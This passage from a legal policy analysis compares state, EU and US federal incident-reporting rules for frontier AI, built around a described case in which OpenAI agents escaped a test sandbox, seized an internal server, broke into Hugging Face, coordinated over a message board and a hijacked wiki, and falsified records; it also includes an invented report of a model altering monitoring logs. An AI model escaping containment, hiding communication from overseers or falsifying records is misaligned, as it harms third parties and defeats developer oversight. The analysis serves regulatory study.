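| During ordinary internal work, a model lies to its developer to hide that it has disabled its monitoring | Possibly | It depends on how much the deception shows about catastrophic risk |

The most serious omission is probably stolen weights. A thief can remove the model's safeguards and run it indefinitely, and the developer can't take it back. The state could help most in the days after the theft, by warning other developers and bringing in federal agencies, but the developer doesn't have to report the theft until it results in a death or injury. That death or injury could happen months later in another country, and the developer might never connect it to its model.

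The value of the weights doesn't make their theft reportable either. A leading model may well be worth more than $1 billion, and property includes intangible property, but when people steal the weights, the model does none of the three things on the catastrophic risk list. A model that copied itself out of the company would be evading control, which is on the list, but the company would have to report it only if there was also deception, an injury or a loss of more than $1 billion.

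When a model injures one person, whether the developer must report it depends on why the model caused the harm. If an agent working in a hospital's computer system ignores its limits, changes a medication record and injures a patient, the developer must report it. If the agent changes the record because a customer told it to, the injury is the same, but the developer has not obviously lost control. Chatbots that encourage self-harm raise a similar problem. At a hearing on the bill in September 2025, Wiener said that cases in which models tried to get children to commit suicide "may or may not" fall within the bill's definitions, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

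State law doesn't require developers to report most sandbox escapes, even those that reach a real victim. After the Hugging Face news, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs. Its witness at the August hearing, Kyla Guru, said the company had found three cases in which Claude entered the systems of real organisations. An outside contractor had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, and the organisations' names were very similar to those of the exercise's targets. Claude had been told that it had no internet access and believed it was still inside the test. That looks like error rather than deception, so the incidents probably weren't reportable, although outsiders broke no rules and three organisations suffered intrusions. Guru added that one of the models involved was not a frontier model, so the reporting duty would not have covered it anyway.

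Someone could argue that the law covers the $900 million case. The law applies to harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and an attack that foreseeably might have cost more than $1 billion could be considered a catastrophic risk that partly materialized. The more natural reading is that the risk materializes only when losses pass $1 billion. A fall in the victim's share price would not count toward that threshold, even though it may be its investors' largest loss.

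A cyberattack that causes very large losses may not be reportable if people oversaw it. In the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, according to Anthropic, but people oversaw it. Even if such a campaign caused billions of dollars in damage, it would not be a cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight", so the developer would probably have no duty to report it to the state.

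### How the trigger became so narrow

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was broader. The bill, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including theft of model weights and serious failures of control. It would also have created a state board and required developers to undergo outside audits and be able to shut their models down. Mission Local reported that eight of California's members of Congress urged Governor Newsom to reject the bill and called the dangers it addressed "hypothetical".

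Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. His objection was not to incident reporting, and he wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. A year later he signed a law that does not require developers to report most kinds of incident until serious harm has occurred.

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. He is defending his own bill, but its wording supports his claim because an incident did not have to involve an injury or deception to be covered.

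SB 53 also began with a much wider definition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, sets out the text as it then stood. By early September most of the definition had changed:

| Part of the definition | July 2025 draft | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised weights | Any unauthorized access, alteration or copying | Only if a death or injury results |
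| Loss of control | Death, injury or damage to money or property | Death or injury |
| Deception | Any outside a test designed to elicit it | Must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Cyberattacks that count toward catastrophic risk | Conducting or assisting in one | Conducting one with no meaningful human oversight |
| Adding up the harm | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | One incident |
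| Deaths or serious injuries needed for a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Only the last change made the definition wider. Under the July draft, OpenAI would probably have had to report the intrusion, because it lost control of its models and they damaged the property of another company, Hugging Face, which had to investigate the breach, replace credentials and rebuild systems. The draft set no minimum amount of damage. Theft of a model's weights would also have triggered a report immediately.

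Wiener and Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told the committee on 11 September that the amendments came from talks with the governor's administration and others. Wiener went through the main changes, including the revenue threshold and the lower penalties, but did not mention the narrower definition of an incident, according to CalMatters. No member asked about it. Committee staff had noted the change in one line of their analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The members voted 12 to 1 to advance the bill. Neither the transcript nor the analysis shows who asked for the requirement of actual harm.

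New York later made a similar change. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required developers to report certain events if the events provided demonstrable evidence of an "increased risk" of critical harm. Those events included a model acting on its own initiative, the theft or escape of weights, and a critical failure of technical controls. Nobody had to be hurt, and the model didn't have to deceive anyone. In March 2026 New York replaced that wording with California's definition.

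New York's earlier wording would have fit the Hugging Face intrusion much better. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the event showed an increased risk, but the state would not also have had to prove deception. The replacement gave developers one definition to follow across the states, but it also brought the gaps in California's definition to New York, four months before the intrusion revealed them.

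### The case for a narrow trigger

A Cal OES spokesperson defended the law by telling Mission Local that it was not meant to make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company" reportable. That is sensible for routine incidents. AI companies deal with stolen passwords and attempted break-ins like any other business, and an emergency office has little use for reports about them.

A broad rule about model behavior could produce even more reports, because agents quite often cheat on tests and exceed their instructions in small ways. If every such act were reportable, developers might send Cal OES thousands of notices, and the few important ones would be easy to miss. A death or a billion-dollar loss is also easier to verify than a tendency to deceive, so developers can tell when they must report and courts can determine whether they broke that duty.

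In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded objections it had received from the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet. The groups said a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days of discovering an incident, and they objected to fines for what might be paperwork errors. A developer in that position might report too much to protect itself, or spend the first two weeks consulting lawyers when it should be fixing the problem.

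Arnold and Llerena reply that the reports are too short to justify such a high threshold. SB 53 requires little more than the date, a brief description and the reason the event qualifies. They would keep narrow triggers for more burdensome disclosures and use wider ones for a simple notice. They also point out that if a law covers only mass casualties and enormous losses, officials will mostly receive reports of events they would hear about anyway, such as an incident that kills 50 people.

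The legislature's own findings support them. It said that prompt reports would inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks" and help them respond when dangerous capabilities appear. Committee staff described the reporting system as a way to identify potential harms before they become catastrophes. A rule that usually requires a report only after someone has been hurt does little for either purpose.

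The argument from clarity works for deaths and property losses, but not for the deception trigger, which is neither broad nor clear and is the only trigger that can give the state an early warning. A rule requiring reports of stolen weights, or of any model that breaks into another organisation's systems, would be easier to apply than the current one and would still exclude routine cheating and ordinary security problems.

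Supporters of the law also say the state can adjust it. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", and Snow told the August hearing much the same. But the law's required annual review covers only the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The Department of Technology can recommend changes to those, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. No agency is required to review the definition of a critical safety incident, and changing it takes a new bill.

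## Checking the same event against European and federal reporting rules

A California official said OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face intrusion to the state, but OpenAI did report it to the EU's AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). The EU's rules cover more kinds of harm than the state laws and set a specific deadline for reporting cyberattacks. The US federal government has no similar rule for frontier models. Its general cyber incident rules mostly require the victim to report, not the company whose model carried out the attack.

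### The European definition of a serious incident

Article 55 of the AI Act covers developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. These developers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted by the law firm network act legal in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

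Sidhu and colleagues reproduce the Act's definition of a serious incident. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

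The European definition sets a much lower threshold than catastrophic risk under the state laws, and it doesn't depend on whether the developer lost control of the model. If an agent changes a hospital record and seriously injures a patient, the definition applies even if the agent was following a customer's instructions.

But like most of California's definition, it requires actual harm. Gomez and colleagues compared SB 53 with the AI Act and found that neither law requires developers to report near misses (cited in Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). Neither law has a way to add up related incidents that are too small to report individually.

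The Act also doesn't define "serious". The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on the definition, but it covers only Article 73, a separate duty for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring, and expressly excludes reports under Article 55. In November 2025 the Commission published a form for Article 55 reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). The form lists the information to include, but a developer still has to decide whether the harm was serious enough to report.

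### Five days for cyberattacks and copied weights

More detailed deadlines come from the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories listed in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets the deadline for a first report by the type of harm:

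| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and copied model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The time limit for reporting starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company needs only a reasonable suspicion, not proof, that the model caused the harm. Until the incident is resolved, it must send an update at least every four weeks.

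The Code differs most from the state laws in how it treats model weights. It requires a developer to report stolen weights within five days, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Its definition covers an outsider who takes the weights and a model that copies itself out of the company. It also covers unauthorized access to weights in secure storage, so an investigator wouldn't have to prove that a copy left the company.

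The legal weakness here is that the Act's own list of harms does not include cybersecurity breaches. The Code can't add to the law, and under its glossary the Act's definitions prevail if the two conflict. A company whose weights had been stolen could therefore argue that no serious incident had happened yet. The AI Office could answer that the theft of such a valuable asset is serious harm to property, and that the Code would have no reason to set a deadline for stolen weights if the theft were not reportable. The AI Office has the better argument against a signatory, which relies on the Code to show that it complies with the Act. It would have a harder case against Meta, which declined to sign and is bound only by the Act's general wording.

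The reporting period for the Hugging Face intrusion most naturally starts on 20 July, when OpenAI learned where its escaped agents had gone. A first report would then have been due by 25 July.

An earlier deadline may have mattered more. On 5 July OpenAI's responders discovered that agents had taken control of its internal software server. The Code doesn't limit cybersecurity breaches to those at other companies. If this breach was serious enough, and if the Act covered the models involved, OpenAI had to report it by 10 July, the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. To write the report, OpenAI would have had to establish how the agents took over the server, just as it was restarting its hacking tests. The AI Office itself could hardly have prevented the attack with a day's notice.

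### Whether the Act covers a model that is still being tested

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model. Küsters, of the German think tank cep, therefore concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident: Reward Hacking Was Not the Whole Story* (2026) that the intrusion probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

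The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that this is a released product, available in Europe, whose provider must report serious incidents. The exemption covers only activity before release, so it doesn't apply to later tests of a model already on sale. OpenAI could reply that the research model did nearly all the damage, but the Act includes harm that a system causes indirectly. Because the agents shared tools and credentials through the message board, it would be hard to show that the GPT-5.6 Sol agents contributed nothing.

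This argument wouldn't work if every agent had run on an unreleased model. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reported that it is unclear how this rule applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test. The Act describes real-world testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. OpenAI didn't set out to test its models on Hugging Face, so the incident fits this description badly. But a test that has reached another company's servers is no longer the kind of laboratory work the exemption seems meant to protect.

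Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models a company never releases publicly may still fall under the Act. The Act's preamble partly supports this view, because it excludes purely internal use only if that use isn't essential to providing a product or service to others and doesn't affect people's rights. A model that writes code for a company's products might therefore be covered, but it's less clear whether a model used only in experiments would be. The preamble also mentions serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, and the Code applies its reporting commitment across the model's entire lifecycle. Neither the preamble nor the Code can override an exemption in the Act itself.

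OpenAI probably had to report the intrusion, mainly because a released model took part. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) also concludes that this event was reportable but that future ones may not be. It would be odd to exempt incidents that involve only unreleased models, since those are the models outsiders know least about.

### What OpenAI told the Commission

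Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that Commission officials said on 31 July that they were in talks with both companies about the recent hacks. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes one official as saying that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public. If that is right, OpenAI contacted the Commission by 21 July, well within five days. But the source is weak, and informing an official isn't necessarily the same as filing a formal report.

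OpenAI did file a formal report at some point. Bastians and Herbosch write that OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office, and Euractiv says that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack. Other accounts are confusing because news of a second incident broke in September. Researchers had found that OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and made about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another.

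On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* (2026) took this to be a report about the wiki, but Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki takeover. Euractiv's version is more likely, because in The Brussels Times' account Regnier didn't specify which incident the report was about. He also declined to say when the report had arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

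A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI did not report a third incident either. Independent researchers found that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm the claim about the flaw.

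Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly, and OpenAI has an argument for that reading in both May cases. The Next Web noted that nobody had stolen anything through the wiki or shown any measurable harm, which leaves no obvious deadline for a report. Still, thousands of agents had taken over someone else's website without permission, and under this reading the AI Office would learn about it from the news. Europe's definition is broader than California's, but the developer still makes the first decision alone, and in both May cases outside researchers alerted the public.

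### What has applied since August 2026

The duty to report began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI was therefore legally required to report, but nobody could yet penalise it for failing to do so. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the AI Office can now enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including those on the risks of loss of control and offensive hacking.

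The Commission can now demand documents, get access to a model for testing and order corrective measures. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Omnibus, a recent set of amendments, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems but did not affect these powers.

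The Commission's first regulatory step was to send information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which recounts the Euronews report, both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests.

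Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests for information but did not name the companies. She listed the topics as security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. None of these topics covers whether a company reported an incident on time, and a request doesn't mean the Commission has found a violation.

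The investigation may settle the argument over Article 2(8), since both companies' incidents happened during tests. If the Commission decides the exemption applies, it will probably have to ask for an amendment before it can require reports about unreleased models.

### American rules that apply to the victim

*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the administration opposes state AI laws and that Congress has yet to pass a federal one. Unless one of the bills now in Congress becomes law, a federal agency will learn about an incident at a frontier developer only if the developer volunteers the information or a more general rule applies.

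The broadest of these is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (**CIRCIA**). It will require companies in critical infrastructure sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. They will also have to report a ransom payment within 24 hours. Companies have no duty to report under the law until a final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline to finish it, and moved its target to May 2026.

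The proposed rule covers 16 sectors, including information technology. It applies to companies above the federal size limit for small businesses and to some smaller ones whose work is especially important. It would almost certainly cover OpenAI. Hugging Face is much smaller, and whether the rule covered it would depend on which size limit CISA applied to its business.

CIRCIA requires a report to CISA from the company whose systems someone has broken into. Hugging Face would therefore have had to report the July attack by OpenAI's models, if the rule had been in force and covered it, but OpenAI would not. The agents had also taken over parts of OpenAI's own network and read its stored secrets. OpenAI might have had to report that less serious break-in as a victim, because the proposed definition of an incident includes a substantial loss of confidentiality and doesn't require the intruder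 to be a person or an outsider.

The **Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)**, which regulates US financial markets, has required listed companies to disclose material cyber incidents since December 2023. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must disclose the incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The attorney general can postpone disclosure to protect national security or public safety.

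This rule did not apply in July because neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had publicly traded shares. If someone stole the weights of the best model at a listed developer, such as Google's parent company Alphabet, the company might have to tell investors within days, although California would not require a report to its emergency office until someone was hurt. The rule covers only incidents that put the company's own systems or information at risk. A listed developer whose model attacked another business might have to warn investors about lawsuits, but that warning would not be a cyber incident report.

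Every state has a **data breach law** that applies when someone obtains personal information without permission. In California, since January 2026, a business must notify the people affected within 30 days of discovering the breach. If more than 500 residents are affected, it must also send the attorney general a copy of the notice. The duty falls on the business that owns or licenses the data. If the data OpenAI's models stole from Hugging Face included the kinds of personal information the law lists, Hugging Face would have to notify people, and OpenAI would not. Source code and model weights don't count as personal information. The EU's data protection law works similarly, with a 72-hour deadline for telling the regulator.

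According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (2026), it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement after OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face's chief executive said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

These rules put the reporting duty on the victim, which makes sense in an ordinary attack because the intruder is a criminal who won't file a report and the victim knows which systems need repair. In July, however, the intruders were models belonging to an identifiable company, which held records of their instructions, reasoning and earlier attempts to escape. A federal agency that relied on victims' reports would have received a detailed account of the break-in and almost nothing about why the models attempted it.

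### Executive Order 14409

The administration took one step on frontier models before the intrusion. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited release to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the White House then considered requiring the government to review the most capable models before release. In June it issued Executive Order 14409, which set up only a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government access to models before deploying them.

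The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release.

Early access can show officials a model's capabilities, but it doesn't require the company to tell them what the model has already done. The framework applies at the point of release, which a model used only internally may never reach. Federal testers could have found that OpenAI's research model was very good at hacking without learning that earlier agents had been leaving one another notes on an internal server since May.

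### Five events under each set of rules

The table below applies the rules to the intrusion and four hypothetical events. In the hypothetical events, the developer has signed the Code and released a model large enough to be covered by both the state and European laws. In the contained escape, an engineer stops the model before it reaches anything outside its test environment. In the customer's attack, people oversee a model as it breaks into another company, and nobody is hurt. In the fatal failure, a model acting outside its limits kills one person without breaking into any computer system. The CIRCIA column applies the rule CISA proposed as if it were in force.

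| Event | State AI laws | EU AI Act and Code | CIRCIA | SEC rule | State breach laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Unclear | Probably reportable, because a released model took part | Unclear whether Hugging Face is covered; OpenAI might have to report the break-in to its own network | Not reportable, as neither company was listed | Unclear; depends on whether the agents obtained personal information |
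| Outsider copies model weights | Not reportable until someone is hurt | Reportable within 5 days | Reportable by the developer | Reportable if the developer is listed and the theft is material | Not reportable |
| Contained escape | Not reportable, unless deception shows a higher catastrophic risk | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Customer's AI-run attack | Probably not reportable | Reportable within 5 days if serious | Reportable by the victim, if covered | Reportable by the victim, if listed and the attack is material | Reportable by the victim, if the attacker obtained personal information |
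| Fatal failure | Reportable | Reportable within 10 days | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |

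## Filing the report: deadlines, contents and confidentiality

From 1 January 2027, a developer that has a critical safety incident may have to report it to California, New York and Illinois. The three states' laws share a definition of such an incident and most of their wording, but the deadlines differ and the reports go to different offices. Counsel Stack, a legal database, reproduces California's reporting section. New York's appears in the State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), and Illinois's is part of SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from the Illinois General Assembly.

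| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Any frontier developer | Any frontier developer | Any frontier developer |
| Recipient | Cal OES | The AI office within DFS | IEMA-OHS and the attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline runs from | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
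| Deadline if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly summaries begin | 2027 | 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the states can fine only the large ones. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in annual revenue would break the law by hiding an incident but would face no penalty under any of the three acts.

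The penalty is small for a large developer. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026) sets the maximum at $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company subject to it. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. Illinois's law has the same higher limit for repeat violations as the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026). In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The laws do not specify whether each day of delay is a new violation.

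Under the 2026 amendment published by the New York State Senate, New York's law covers only frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. It would cover GPT-5.6 Sol if anyone in New York used it, but it might not cover an unreleased model that a company trains and tests entirely in other states.

### Outdated accounts of the New York law

Many descriptions of the RAISE Act are wrong because they were written before its first version was replaced. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite much of it to match California's law. She had also wanted California's deadline. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that her proposal gave companies 15 days and required a report only when an incident had definitely happened. Legislators held out for a 72-hour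 deadline and a requirement to report when a company reasonably believes an incident has happened.

Hochul signed the rewritten law on 27 March 2026. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, the new version covers fewer developers, reduces the penalties and delays enforcement to January 2027. It kept the 72-hour deadline. New York already had a similar deadline for local governments, which must report a cyberattack within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Municipal Law Section 995-B* (2025).

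Illinois copied the 72-hour reporting deadline. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says the governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, two days before OpenAI's agents regained internet access.

### The 24-hour rule

All three laws set a faster deadline when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must notify whichever authority suits the incident, such as a local police force. CalMatters (2025) described this as a quicker report to the state, but the notice doesn't have to go to Cal OES. Illinois clearly requires the ordinary report as well. California and New York make the ordinary duty "subject to" the emergency one, which a developer could read to mean that the emergency notice replaces the ordinary report. The better reading is that both apply, because a company can easily do both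 and the most dangerous incidents might otherwise never reach the office meant to review them.

A more serious problem is that the 24-hour rule applies only once an event is a critical safety incident. If a model escaped into a hospital's network and could shut off the ventilators at any moment, patients would be at imminent risk of death. But until a patient was injured, the escape would count as a critical safety incident only if the model had also deceived its developer in the way the definition specifies. A sensible company would call the hospital and the police anyway, but the reporting laws would not require it to.

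### When the clock starts

None of the laws defines "discover" or specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's. In California a developer could argue that it discovers a critical safety incident only when it concludes that the event meets the definition. Its lawyers might take weeks to reach that conclusion, and the 15-day reporting period would not start until they did.

Illinois's wording leaves less room for delay. The 72 hours start when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief", whether or not anyone at the company has concluded that an incident occurred. New York uses the same test but adds an alternative, 72 hours from "a determination" that an incident has occurred. A court would probably apply the earlier date if a developer claimed it could choose the later one, because that choice would make the reasonable belief test pointless.

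A company that reports an incident to Illinois after three days may wait another 12 days before telling California. The report is so short that the company has little reason to wait, but Cal OES could be the last of the three offices to hear about an incident at a company based in California.

### The deadlines in the Hugging Face case

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI staff reportedly found signs of the escape in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. If the intrusion had been reportable, all three laws had been in force, and staff had made a finding that counted as discovery on 18 July, the 72-hour deadline would have been 21 July and California's 2 August.

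OpenAI told the public about the break-in on 21 July. Under the 72-hour rule, New York and Illinois would have learned of it at about the same time as the public, while California could have waited 12 days longer. Both deadlines would also have passed before OpenAI first spoke publicly about the message board on 5 August.

The result changes a great deal with the starting date:

| What OpenAI knew, and when | 72-hour deadline | California deadline |
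|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board | 29 May to 3 June | 10 to 15 June |
| 27 June: responders traced an alert to the hacking test and the message board | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July: responders discovered that agents had taken over the software server | 8 July | 20 July |
| 18 July: staff found signs of the escape in the logs | 21 July | 2 August |
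| 20 July: OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |
| 26 August: OpenAI and its outside investigators published their reports, including the falsified records | 29 August | 10 September |

If OpenAI knew in May, even California's deadline would have passed almost four weeks before the break-in. A report filed within 72 hours would have arrived before OpenAI began training its persistent model on 11 June. Officials could have asked about the software server while the company still had time to close off its route to the internet.

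The May date is hard to defend legally, however. The break-in happened in July, so OpenAI could not have discovered it in May. The state could treat the events of both months as one incident, but none of the laws defines where an incident begins or ends. Or it could argue that the May events were themselves a critical safety incident, but they injured nobody, and OpenAI did not mention deception in its account of what its team saw.

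OpenAI could instead argue for a very late discovery date. Since the case for reporting rests on deception, the company could claim it had no critical safety incident to discover until it knew that agents had falsified their records. It may have known that well before 26 August, but outsiders can't tell. Making the duty to report depend on deception therefore delays reports as well as reducing their number.

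Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Mission Local that "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it" was an open question. The outside investigators could not answer that question because they had agreed not to examine how well the company investigated and fixed the problem.

### What the report contains

Each state's reporting form must ask for four things:

- the date of the incident;
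- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- "a short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

Illinois's law lists only the first three as required disclosures, although the state's form must also include a question about internal use. The laws don't define internal use, so a developer could answer "no" for a model that escaped during a test.

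A report can satisfy all of this in three sentences. The specimen below describes an invented incident at an invented company.

> *This report is invented.* On 3 March 2027, during internal use, one of our frontier models altered the activity records that our monitoring software reads. This happened outside any evaluation designed to elicit such behavior. It qualifies as a critical safety incident because the model used deceptive techniques to subvert our monitoring, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

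An official reading it could not tell whether the model had changed one line of a log or had hidden several weeks of hacking. The report leaves out:

- which model it was, how many copies were running, and whether they still are;
- what task the model had, and why it altered the records;
- whether it reached anyone else's systems;
- when staff noticed;
- what the company has done about it;
- whether anything similar had happened before;
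- whether the company has a reliable copy of the original records.

The required contents leave out the date when staff noticed the incident, which is particularly odd because the deadline depends on when the developer discovered the incident or learned enough about it. The only date the form must include is when the incident happened, so an office can't tell from the required contents whether a report is late.

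The laws set a minimum, so the offices can add questions to their forms, but a developer that supplies only the required items has a strong argument that it has complied. The requirement to give reasons also gives a company's lawyers cause to write as little as possible. To file on grounds of deception, the company must state that its own model demonstrated a higher catastrophic risk, and none of the reporting sections prevents a state from using that statement against it later.

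New York and Illinois require large developers to file a separate disclosure statement that names three contacts, one of whom is responsible for answering the government's questions. The penalty for failing to file it is $1,000 a day. SB 53 does not require such a statement.

### Correcting and completing the first report

A developer that learns more after filing "may" send an amended report. None of the three laws requires one.

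OpenAI could therefore have given a state its July explanation of why the agents attacked, and left it uncorrected after the August investigation reached a different one. The laws forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements made in good faith and reasonable at the time, which would probably include an honest early mistake.

Europe's Code of Practice requires much more than the state laws. According to METR's (2026) comparison of the state and European rules, a company that has signed the Code must send a final report within 60 days of resolving an incident. Its reports must include the chain of events, a root cause analysis, any patterns that monitoring detected, and the corrective measures the company has taken or recommends. The company must also keep its documentation for at least five years. For the Hugging Face intrusion, the Code would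 have required OpenAI to explain how the sandbox failed and why the agents attacked, while the state laws would have required only a short description.

New York may be able to narrow the difference without a new law. The 2026 amendment lets the DFS office make rules and consider additional reporting requirements, including "post-critical safety incident information", so the office could require a follow-up report. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), concludes that California still needs to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents.

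### Who can read the reports

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* web page links to a confidential portal where developers and members of the public can file reports. Cal OES must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review reports from the public. New York and Illinois have the same rule.

All three states exempt developers' incident reports from their public records laws. New York's exemption explicitly continues to apply after the office sends a report to another government body. But state exemptions don't bind federal agencies, which follow the federal Freedom of Information Act and its exceptions.

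Companies have good reason to want this protection, since a useful report might describe an unpatched flaw or explain how a model got past its monitoring. But the exemptions cover the whole report, however harmless its contents, and the laws do not require a state to publish a redacted version. So the public can't compare what a company told the state with what it announced publicly.

Officials can share reports with others in government:

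- **California** allows Cal OES or the attorney general to send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies.
- **New York** allows the DFS office to send them to any other governmental entity, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general.
- **Illinois** has a list much like California's, but the attorney general receives every report directly from the developer.

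California and Illinois require officials to "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity before sharing a report. New York leaves that to the office's discretion. The California and Illinois lists of permitted recipients don't clearly allow the two states to share reports with each other, since "state agencies" most naturally means a state's own agencies. New York's wording is broad enough to include other states.

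The laws do not provide for sharing reports with other developers, who might have the same weakness, or with the victim. If an unknown developer's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face and the developer had reported the break-in to California, Cal OES would have had no duty to tell Hugging Face who was responsible.

### The yearly summaries

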